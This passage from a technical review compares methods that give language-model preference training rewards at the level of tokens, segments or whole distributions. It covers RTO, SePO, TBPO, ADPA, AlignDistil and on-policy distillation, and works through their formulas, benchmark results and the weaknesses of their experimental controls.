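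Choosing Φ = V\* makes each token's reward equal to its advantage. In the example, let β = 1 and suppose that the reference policy always writes "It is" and then picks "42" or "41" with equal probability. The advantages are then 0 for "It", 0 for "is", 0.64 for "42" and −2.36 for "41".

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect how quickly training approaches that policy. PPO makes a limited number of noisy updates, and a reward is easier to learn from when it arrives soon after the token responsible for it. Dividing credit among tokens can therefore speed up training even if the division doesn't match a person's view of which tokens were good.

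### Reading rewards off a DPO model

Zhong and colleagues call their method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). The developer first trains a DPO model on the preference pairs. PPO then samples responses from the current policy π and gives the token at position t the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

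The first term is the estimated advantage and the second is the KL penalty. The last token's reward also includes β₃ times the score that an ordinary reward model assigns to the whole response. Zhong and colleagues include this score because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

The ratio of β₁ to β₂ matters a great deal. Without the reward model's score, the optimal policy is proportional to

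$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If β₁ equals β₂, this is the DPO model, and PPO would use a lot of compute to reproduce a model the developer already has. Zhong and colleagues used β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.01 in their main experiment, so the exponent is 5 and the policy moves well beyond the DPO model. They trained that DPO model with β = 0.1. If it were exactly optimal, the exponent of 5 would give the optimal policy for the same reward at β = 0.02. Their PPO code also normalises rewards, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

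This method adds a DPO training run and a pass through the DPO model for each sampled response. One pass gives the probabilities of all the chosen tokens, and PPO already computes the reference model's probabilities for the KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues estimate that total compute is similar to ordinary PPO's, because their separate reward model and their critic, the network that predicts future reward during PPO, can be much smaller.

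### What the RTO experiments isolate

The main experiment started from a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on example responses. Zhong and colleagues trained it further on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. For PPO, they used only the dataset's prompts. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges whether each response is better than a reference model's. The win rates below adjust for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

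| Method | Source of the total reward | When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | – | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | none | – | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 8B reward model | end of response | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | DPO model and 1B reward model | every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO by sentence | DPO model and 1B reward model | end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
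| RTO, delayed | DPO model and 1B reward model | end of response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| DPO reward for shaping only | 1B reward model | every token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The most informative comparison is between the three versions of RTO, which give each response the same total reward. They therefore share an optimal policy and differ only in when the rewards arrive. Moving the rewards from the end of the response to each token raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points and the Arena-Hard score by 7.2. This is good evidence that earlier rewards helped PPO in this setup.

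The shaping-only version subtracts the DPO model's total for the whole response from the last token's reward. The token rewards then sum to the score of the 1-billion-parameter reward model, and the DPO log ratios only move credit between tokens. This version scored 27.52 on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.00 for full RTO. With 805 prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so the difference is negligible. Full RTO was about a point better on Arena-Hard. The DPO model therefore seems to help mainly by distributing rewards over the response, rather than by changing which responses have the highest total reward.

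The 7.5-point gap between RTO and ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to interpret. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and started its critic from that model, while RTO started its critic from the 1-billion-parameter reward model. The policy learning rates also differed, at 8 × 10⁻⁷ for PPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for RTO. PPO with the small reward model's score at the end of each response and no DPO signal would be a cleaner baseline for the shaping result.

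These results also do not show that the DPO model gives credit to the right tokens. Testing that would require a comparison with other dense rewards that have the same total, such as an equal share for every token or shaping with an unrelated potential. If those rewards worked as well, the benefit would come from frequent rewards rather than accurate ones.

Zhong and colleagues also trained on fractions of the dataset and found that RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about one eighth of the data. PPO stopped improving early, while RTO continued to improve with more data. They do not specify whether they also trained the DPO model on only the smaller fraction. If they trained it on all the preference pairs, the result would show that RTO needs fewer prompts for PPO training, but not that it needs fewer human comparisons. An eightfold saving is valuable either way, but far smaller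 than the exponential difference in their counting argument.

A smaller experiment on summaries of Reddit posts used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and no additional reward model. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's 61% of the time, and to PPO's and delayed RTO's 67% of the time each. Each comparison used only 100 posts, so the standard error is about five percentage points. PPO was also a weak baseline, winning only 41% of comparisons against the model before preference training.

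SimPO, another relevant baseline, trains directly on preference pairs, without a reference model or reinforcement learning. In the main experiment it scored 25.46 on AlpacaEval 2, close to RTO's 27.00. RTO had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, at 20.3 against 14.5.

### Training only on selected tokens

A developer can also use a DPO model's token scores to decide which parts of the existing responses to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, call this approach SePO. They train a small DPO model, the oracle, and score each token by log(π_oracle/π_ref). They then keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. The loss is

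$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t) - \frac{\gamma}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\right),$$

where W and L are the selected tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, w and l mark the response a token comes from, and γ sets the scale. This trains the policy to make the selected good tokens more likely relative to the selected bad ones. It needs no sampled responses or reference model while training the policy. The model still has to process the unselected tokens as context, so training on 30% of the tokens doesn't reduce computation by 70%.

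With a 1.1-billion-parameter oracle, SePO raised LLaMA2-Chat-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score to 14.4%, compared with 7.8% for DPO and 13.6% for SimPO. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were 17.5%, 13.7% and 16.4% respectively. SimPO is the closer comparison because, like SePO, it averages over tokens and uses no reference model. SePO did worse on mathematics and coding, winning only 40% of comparisons. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on a continuous chain of reasoning, which token selection interrupts.

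Tests of different selection rates help separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of the rest of the loss. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.4% to 14.8% as the selection rate rose from 10% to 50%, then stayed near 14.7% at higher rates. Training on half the tokens was therefore about as good as training on nearly all of them. SePO may help more when the data are a poor match for the model. On an older, lower-quality preference dataset, DPO lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 8.4% to 7.4%, while SePO raised it to 8.8%.

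Training on poor token scores can make a policy worse. A 1.1-billion-parameter policy did worse than before training when the oracle, the model that scores tokens, had learned from less than 40% of the preference pairs. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies, the thresholds were 50% and 70%. Larger oracles also worked better. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy scored 1.8 points higher with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle than with a 410-million-parameter one, and 9.2 points higher than with a 70-million-parameter one.

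### Fitting scores that add up to the preference

Instead of training a DPO model, one can train a network to output a reward for each token and fit the combined rewards to the comparisons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, combine them with a function f, so that for two responses

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(f(r^w_1,\dots,r^w_{H_w}) - f(r^l_1,\dots,r^l_{H_l})\big).$$

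The same approach works for rankings of more than two responses. Once trained, the network scores all the tokens of a new response in one pass. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers retrained the network as the language model changed, but only during the first half of training. This used 25–30% less computation than retraining it throughout.

Adding up the token rewards, the natural choice for f, can create a length bias because the network's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every additional token raises the total. Ten tokens worth 0.8 each add up to 8, while twenty tokens worth 0.5 each add up to 10, so the sum ranks the longer, weaker response higher. Averaging gives 0.8 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also try a soft maximum, which suits tasks where one key token matters most, and a soft minimum, which would suit responses that a single mistake ruins.

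Averaging token rewards in the preference model does not solve the problem, because PPO maximises their sum and would still reward the twenty weaker tokens more highly. PPO's optimal policy then differs from the one that is best under the fitted preference model. Reward shaping does not prevent this mismatch, since it guarantees the same optimal policy only when the total rewards agree.

The measured benefit of token rewards varies between models. On Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B, an update to the 2023 paper reports a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 45.8 with token rewards and 40.8 with whole-response rewards, and Arena-Hard scores of 49.3 and 36.6. But on the smaller Phi-3-mini, Yin and colleagues found almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2 (27.8 against 27.1), and token rewards did worse on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 31.3).

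### Sentences and segments

Yin and colleagues argue that a token is often too small a unit to score reliably. Tokens can be fragments of words, and a reward model that reads from left to right has to score a fragment before it sees the rest of the word. They fit rewards to segments instead, typically three to seven words long. A new segment starts wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. The method uses ordinary comparisons of whole responses and predicts the preference by averaging the segment rewards in each response.

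They trained reward models and policies at several levels of detail:

| Model and benchmark | Whole response | Sentence | Segment | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | 31.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Phi-3.1-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | 19.4 | – | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Phi-3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | 19.5 | – | 28.5 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2 | – | 25.1 | 23.8 |
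| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.7 | – | 30.4 | 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best in all six comparisons, though on Llama-3-8B their AlpacaEval 2 lead over token rewards was only 1.3 points, within sampling error. Sentence rewards were less consistent. On Phi-3-mini, they raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 29.1% to 32.9% but lowered the length-adjusted rate, because the average response grew from 2,164 to 2,626 characters.

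Token rewards did better than sentence rewards in the RTO experiment, which seems to conflict with the advantage of larger units, but the two experiments changed different things. Zhong and colleagues kept the token scores fixed and delayed some of them, so only the timing changed. Yin and colleagues trained a new reward model for each unit, which also changed the quality of the scores. Plausibly, both results arise because frequent rewards help PPO, but rewards for very small units are harder to learn from whole-response comparisons. Segments may work well because they provide frequent rewards without scoring such small units.

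The results depend on how the rewards are normalised, however. PPO implementations usually subtract the rewards' mean and divide by their standard deviation. Segment rewards vary with their position in the response, so Yin and colleagues fit a separate mean and standard deviation for each position. Without normalisation, segment rewards gave Phi-3-mini a score of 19.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1 for whole-response rewards. Using one mean and standard deviation for all segments gave 17.3.

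They also spread each segment's reward evenly over its tokens. Placing it all on one token per segment leaves the total unchanged, so the optimal policy is the same. With that change, responses became longer and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 31.1 to 26.0, but the unadjusted score did not change and the Arena-Hard score rose from 34.0 to 39.1. Denser rewards changed the outcome of training here, but whether they improved it depends on how much weight one gives to length.

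### Redistributing a finished reward model's score

A developer who already has a reward model for whole responses can avoid fitting a new one. Let R(x, y₁…y_t) be the score that the model gives to the prompt and the first t tokens. The reward for token t can then be the change that it causes:

$$r_t = R(x,y_1\dots y_t) - R(x,y_1\dots y_{t-1}).$$

R3HF, a method from 2024, rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score for the response so far. If the score is 0 for the prompt alone, then 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0 as the tokens of "It is 42" are added, the token rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 1.9. They add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. This is reward shaping with the partial score as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the partial scores are poor. It also takes little extra compute, since a standard reward model already processes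 every prefix and can output all the partial scores in one pass.

Ordinary reward models often score partial responses inaccurately, as the earlier measurements showed, so a sudden rise in the partial score may reflect how the model handles incomplete text rather than the quality of the last token. These errors can slow training, but they do not change its optimum.

Yin and colleagues tested a related approach by using an ordinary reward model to score segments. Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 18.9 before training to 14.4, and its average response shrank to 691 characters. The paper's description suggests that the rewards were the partial scores rather than the differences between them. Adding up partial scores counts the quality of an early passage again at every later segment, as adding up Q^μ did in the earlier example, so the optimal policy changes. The result is evidence against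 using raw partial scores as rewards, but it does not test R3HF.

Zhong and colleagues describe another method, from Chan and colleagues (2024), that divides the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token. The token rewards still add up to the final score. But attention weights are never negative, so when a response has a negative score, every token receives a penalty or nothing, even the good ones.

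### Putting the preference model on each token

All the methods so far start from a preference model for whole responses. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) instead assumes a Bradley–Terry model at every position. Its method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), compares the t-th token of the preferred response with the t-th token of the rejected one. The probability that the preferred response's token wins is σ(S(s^w_t, a^w_t) − S(s^l_t, a^l_t)), where S is the token's value or advantage when the reference policy writes the rest of the response.

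The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, and one prefix may already be much better than the other. A weight w_t corrects for this. In the simplest, logistic version, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)} - \log w_t\right]\right),$$

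where T is the length of the shorter response. With one-token responses, w_t is 1 and this is the DPO loss. The experiments used a different member of the same family of losses, which lets the developer adjust how much weight to give uncertain examples. One variant, TBPO-Q, estimates w_t with a small network attached to the language model. The other, TBPO-A, estimates it from the current and reference probabilities. Neither needs a reward model or newly sampled responses, so the cost is close to that of DPO.

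Nguyen and colleagues report these average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | DPO | BPO | Best earlier token-level method | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

BPO is the most useful control because it uses the same kind of loss as TBPO but applies it to whole responses. TBPO's lead of 2.4 to 4.8 points over BPO suggests that the token-level version helps. However, TBPO also averages over positions, so some of the gain could come from how it treats length. With Llama 3 8B, the largest gain over DPO was on the ARC reasoning benchmark, where TBPO-A scored 64.1 against 56.1. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, it scored 79.2 against 74.2. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO had the highest length-adjusted win rates and produced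 shorter responses than the other methods. The RTO experiment used different benchmarks, so these results do not show whether TBPO or RTO is better.

The theory depends on a strong assumption. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. If there are two positions and response A has a 70% chance of winning at each, then A beats B 49% of the time and B beats A 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases, each response wins at one position, but people comparing them still have to choose one. The product is therefore not a complete model of human preferences. Nguyen and colleagues describe their objective as a surrogate and acknowledge that better local choices do not always produce a better response.

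They also prove that, with enough model capacity, minimising the loss gives the optimal policy for their token-level objective. That objective uses the advantage under the reference policy, which, like rollout averages, can favour the wrong token. Another limitation is that the loss ignores tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. If people prefer a 100-token answer to a 300-token one, the last 200 tokens of the rejected answer don't affect the loss, even if they are why people rejected it.

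### Are the token scores accurate?

A method can score higher on benchmarks without giving credit to the right tokens, because inaccurate shaping can still speed up training. More direct evidence is limited. The summary with a false salary, described earlier, shows that a DPO model can identify specific errors, but it is only one example.

Yin and colleagues compare their segment model with a token-level one on two responses from PPO training. The token-level model gave high rewards to only part of some words, such as "Truths". In a response about earthquakes that repeated one sentence several times, the token-level model kept rewarding tokens in the repetitions, while the segment model gave them low scores. These examples illustrate a real risk, but the researchers chose them to support their method, and the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

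Uneven credit within a word can also be correct. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and writes the name as two tokens, "Syd" and "ney". The mistake happens at "Syd". After that token, the optimal and reference policies both write "ney" almost every time, so the advantage of "ney" is close to zero. A person marking errors would probably highlight the whole word. Anyone testing scores against human labels would therefore need to decide whether a score should mark every wrong token or only the token that caused the error.

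Because whole-response comparisons cannot settle the division of credit, some methods bring in other information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, ask a language model to rewrite a response in two ways, one better and one worse. They do not use the rewrites themselves. Instead, they measure how likely each token of the original response is under the two prompts and calculate

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi(a_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5,$$

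where y_{<t} is the response up to that point. A token that is three times as likely under the "better" prompt gets a score of 0.25. This takes two additional passes for each response but no human token labels or separate reward training.

Zhou and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss and add a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The human comparisons still determine which response should win, while the added term influences how training divides credit among the tokens. The method outperformed DPO by up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard in tests with Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Gemma-2-9B. However, the token scores depend on what the prompted model treats as a better response, and the prompts define "better" partly as more concise. If the people who supplied the comparisons prefer detailed answers, the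 added term could push the trained model away from the answers they prefer.

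## Getting distribution-level rewards from a teacher model

A distribution-level reward needs no human labels for individual tokens, because comparing a model's probabilities before and after preference training gives a log ratio for every token in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues use these log ratios to train small models in a method called Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA). In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger.

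### The ADPA procedure

A developer who uses ADPA takes five steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on example responses. Gao and colleagues used about 10,000. The fine-tuned teacher is the reference teacher, π_ref.
2. Train a copy of the reference teacher with DPO on preference pairs. This copy is the DPO teacher, π_dpo.
3. Have the student write a response ŷ to each prompt in the preference data.
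4. Run both teachers over these responses and store log(π_dpo/π_ref) for the 50 most probable tokens at each position.
5. Train the student on the stored values and on the preferred response y from the preference data.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\left[-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid u_i) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}\right],$$

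where H is the length of y, u_i is the prompt plus the first i − 1 tokens of y, and s_t is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of ŷ. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. The second, the advantage term, raises the average log ratio of the tokens that the student would write next. The weight γ balances the two and absorbs the constant β that turns a log ratio into an advantage.

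The teachers' lists of 50 tokens can differ. If a token is only on the DPO teacher's list, Gao and colleagues replace its reference probability with the lowest probability on the reference teacher's list. Suppose DPO raises a token from one in a million to 1%, and the lowest probability on the reference list is 0.05%. The stored log ratio is then 3.0 instead of 9.2, so the rule reduces extreme rewards. If a token is only on the reference teacher's list, they leave it out, which amounts to a log ratio of zero. A token that DPO lowered from 2% to 0.01% has a log ratio of −5.3, but if it drops off the DPO teacher's list, the student receives no penalty for writing it.

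### Why the advantage term needs a counterweight

At a fixed prefix, the advantage term is the average of the log ratios, weighted by the student's probabilities. It is linear in those probabilities, so it is largest when the student puts all its probability on the token with the highest log ratio.

Suppose the reference teacher gives two tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and DPO changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are −0.12 and 0.69. The advantage term alone would train the student to write the second token every time, although the DPO teacher writes it only 20% of the time. PPO normally prevents this with a KL penalty, but the ADPA loss has none.

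The supervised term acts as the counterweight, because −log π_θ grows without limit as the probability of a preferred token approaches zero. Suppose the preferred responses continue from this prefix with the first token 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Minimising both terms together gives:

| γ | Student's probability for the second token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 71% |
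| 5 | 81% |
| no supervised term | 100% |

In a real training run, the protection from the supervised term is less direct. The supervised term applies at prefixes of the preferred response, while the advantage term applies at prefixes of the student's own response, and the two responses usually share little beyond the prompt. At prefixes outside the preferred response, the supervised term constrains the student only because the same network weights produce the probabilities at every prefix.

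The gradient also slows the concentration. Write ρ(a) for the log ratio of token a, ρ̄ for its average under the student, and z_a for the logit, the number that the network outputs for a before normalising. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,\rho(b) = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(\rho(a)-\bar\rho\big).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of one in a million, a short ADPA run barely changes that probability, however high the token's log ratio. The run therefore mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already fairly likely under the student.

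Gao and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 5 on a student model, Danube2-1.8B, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral teacher. The student's average score from a separate reward model rose until γ reached 3, then fell. They attribute the fall to over-optimisation. The linear term is a plausible cause, since it pushes the student towards a single token more strongly as γ grows. Measuring whether the student's next-token probabilities became more concentrated above γ = 3 would test this more directly.

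The printed loss averages the supervised term over tokens but sums the advantage term, so for a 200-token response, γ = 3 would equal a weight of 600 on a per-token average. Two variants in the same paper average both terms, so anyone copying the value 3 should check whether the code sums or averages the advantage term.

### The comparison with PPO

Gao and colleagues also trained students using PPO, with rewards from the same two teachers. GPT-4 then compared each of these students' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts with those of the ADPA student.

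| Training algorithm | Reward | Win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | sequence-level | 27.7% |
| PPO | token-level | 40.0% |
| ADPA | distribution-level | 50.0% (by definition) |

The last figure compares ADPA with itself, so it is not a measurement. The other two show that ADPA clearly beat both PPO students. Its validation scores were also steadier during training. These results do not show that the distribution-level reward caused the improvement, because the training algorithm also changed. PPO kept sampling new responses and had to learn a critic, while ADPA trained on a fixed set of responses. The PPO rewards also included a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned student, so PPO and ADPA would lead to different policies even with unlimited training.

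The two PPO students make a cleaner comparison, because they had the same total reward, KL penalty and supervised loss but differed in whether the reward arrived at each token or at the end. The token-level student did 12.3 points better against the common opponent, which agrees with the RTO experiment on delayed rewards. Gao and colleagues have no such controlled test of the step from token-level to distribution-level rewards. One could run it by keeping the ADPA loss and the stored responses, and replacing the sum over the vocabulary with the log ratio of a single token drawn from the student.

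ADPA's lead over other methods also depends on the benchmark. With LLaMA-2-7B as the student and about 7,000 preference pairs, every method except ADPA's extended version won at most 32.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons against ADPA. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, ADPA scored 4.53, below supervised fine-tuning (4.70) and ordinary distillation (4.72). With the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, ADPA led on both benchmarks, scoring 3.88 on MT-Bench against 3.40 for DPO. The 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 6.26, so most of the gap between student and teacher remained.

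The extended version, ADPA+, first trains the student to match the DPO teacher's probabilities on both preferred and rejected responses, then applies ADPA. On the same dataset, ADPA+ beat plain ADPA in 53.8% to 61.0% of comparisons for three of the four students and tied with it for the smallest (49.0%). It raised LLaMA-2-7B's MT-Bench score to 5.08. These results suggest that ADPA works better when the student already resembles the teacher.

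### Removing the reference teacher and changing the prefixes

Without the reference teacher, the reward for a token is log π_dpo(a|s), which measures how likely the token is rather than how much preference training changed that probability. In the two-token example, this reward would push the student towards the first token, even though DPO had made it less likely. Students trained this way won 31.6% (Danube3-500M), 36.6% (Danube2-1.8B) and 46.2% (LLaMA-2-7B) of comparisons against students trained with full ADPA.

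However, the ablation does not compare ADPA with ordinary distillation. ADPA's advantage term is still linear, so it pushes the student towards the teacher's most probable token, whereas matching the teacher's probabilities would keep the student's choices varied.

Gao and colleagues then tested other ways of using the log ratios with Danube2-1.8B. One trained the student to copy the token with the highest advantage at each prefix. A learner finds this token with a single request in the O(1) count, yet the student won only 41.8% of comparisons against ADPA. Copying has the same optimum as the advantage term, but it pushes the student strongly towards the chosen token even when the student gives that token almost no probability. An unreliable log ratio for a rare token can therefore do much more damage than it would with the advantage term.

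Another variant, which trained the student to match a softmax of the advantages, had a win rate of 28.2%. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(advantage/β). This target leaves out the reference probabilities and also appears to omit the division by β. Without that division, and with β = 0.05, a token that DPO made twice as likely would get only 2^0.05, or 1.035, times the weight of an unchanged token. The target would be nearly uniform, so the poor result is weak evidence about softmax targets in general.

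The source of the prefixes mattered as well:

| Responses that supply the prefixes | Win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|
| Written by the teacher | 30.5% |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 30.6% |
| Dispreferred responses in the dataset | 49.1% |
| Written by the student (ADPA) | 50.0% (by definition) |

Gao and colleagues think this happens because a student that trains on its own text sees the prefixes it will later have to continue. The dispreferred responses don't fit this explanation, because the student didn't write them either, yet they worked as well as its own text, within sampling error. Perhaps weaker text contains mistakes like the student's, so the teachers' log ratios cover the choices that the student gets wrong. If the result held for other models, a developer could skip the sampling step, but it comes from one student and one dataset.

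*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the choice of model that writes the training responses had only limited effects. In its experiments, the learning rate mainly determined how much the student forgot and how sparse the weight updates were.

### AlignDistil

AlignDistil, a method from 2025, gives the student a complete set of target probabilities instead of a linear reward. It starts from the objective behind RTO, which uses the DPO log ratio as the reward and adds a KL penalty. If β₀ is the penalty strength used in DPO and β the strength in the new training run, the target at each prefix is

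$$\pi^\dagger(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta_0/\beta},$$

and the student minimises the divergence KL(π_θ‖π†). As with RTO, the target goes beyond the DPO model when the exponent is above 1. This matters because teacher and student start from the same model here. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) asks what distillation can add when the two share both their starting point and their data. For AlignDistil, the answer is this extrapolation.

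The AlignDistil paper presents this as equivalent to the original objective for whole responses. According to an independent calculation, the equivalence is exact when β₀ = β but fails in general. Suppose β₀/β = 2 and the reference and DPO models both open with A or B with equal probability. They agree on everything after A. After B, the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the DPO model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. AlignDistil's token-by-token target ignores the resulting difference in later reward, so it opens with B 50% of the time. The optimum for whole responses opens with B 62% of the time because the model can earn more reward after B than after A.

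AlignDistil replaces the reference model in the log ratio with a "reverse" DPO model, trained with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. It also extrapolates further at positions where the two models disagree more. The reverse model made the reward slightly more accurate. On 1,000 held-out preference pairs, the plain DPO reward was higher for the preferred response 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the reward that uses the reverse model and 71.2% for an ordinary reward model.

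On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AlignDistil's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 19.5 when the student trained on its own responses and 21.2 when it trained on the dataset's preferred responses. PPO scored 18.1, RTO 16.5 and DPO 14.4. On the older Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the two AlignDistil versions scored 12.9 and 11.8, and RTO scored 8.9. The judge was another Qwen model, so these scores aren't comparable with those from GPT-4. Training on preferred responses did no clear harm here, unlike in ADPA's ablation. This may be because the teacher and student had the same size and origin, so they differed less in which text was familiar to them.

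Stronger extrapolation, like a high γ, can improve scores but has a drawback. Increasing a constant extrapolation weight from 1.0 to 2.0 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.4 to 25.2, but nearly doubled the average response length, from 2,332 to 4,434. The adaptive version scored 21.2 with an average length of 2,424.

AlignDistil also provides the comparison that ADPA lacks. It trains on 10,000 prompts with the same reward and the same KL penalty at the sequence, token and distribution levels. The sequence-level version improved slowest, and the distribution-level version improved more than twice as fast as the token-level one. This is fairly direct evidence that using every token's value speeds up training, although the curves track the reward that training maximises, not an independent measure of quality. The gain is a factor of about two, whereas the sample counts for finding the best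 next token differ by a factor of K.

### On-policy distillation

Most recent work on training with a teacher's probabilities uses one teacher instead of two. In on-policy distillation, the student π_θ writes a response, the teacher π_T computes its probabilities at each prefix, and training minimises KL(π_θ‖π_T). This is the same as maximising the average of log(π_T/π_θ) under the student. The formula resembles ADPA's advantage term, but has the student's probability in the denominator instead of the reference teacher's. The reward for a token therefore shrinks as the student writes it more often, and training settles at the teacher's probabilities.

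The two-token example shows how much these choices matter when the DPO model is the teacher:

| What training maximises at the prefix | Best probability for the second token |
|---|---|
| Average of log(π_dpo/π_ref), ADPA's advantage term | 100% |
| Average of log π_dpo, ADPA without the reference teacher | 0% |
| −KL(π_θ‖π_dpo), on-policy distillation | 20% |
| −KL(π_θ‖π†) with β₀/β = 2, AlignDistil's basic target | 36% |

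*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) distinguishes three versions of on-policy distillation. The version that needs the least compute uses a token-level reward, the log ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token that the student wrote. The other two compare the models' probabilities over the full vocabulary or over the k most probable tokens.

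The best-known savings in computation come from the token-level version. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% through supervised training on more teacher responses would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. It also cites the Qwen team, who reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

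Thinking Machines Lab also ran a closer comparison, in which it trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation reached the teacher's performance in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, but the reinforcement learning run had to find the good policy first. These experiments show that a dense signal from a finished teacher is efficient, but not that the full distribution is better than one token's score. They also concern mathematics rather than human preferences.

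*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals using one teacher and one student, each with 7 billion parameters. The distribution-level version uses the teacher's k most probable tokens and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to one over that set. "Masking" means ignoring special tokens, such as end-of-response markers, that the two models handle differently. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, on which the student scored 28.2 before this training and the teacher scored 56.0.

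| Signal | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top k tokens | 41.7 | 41.5 |

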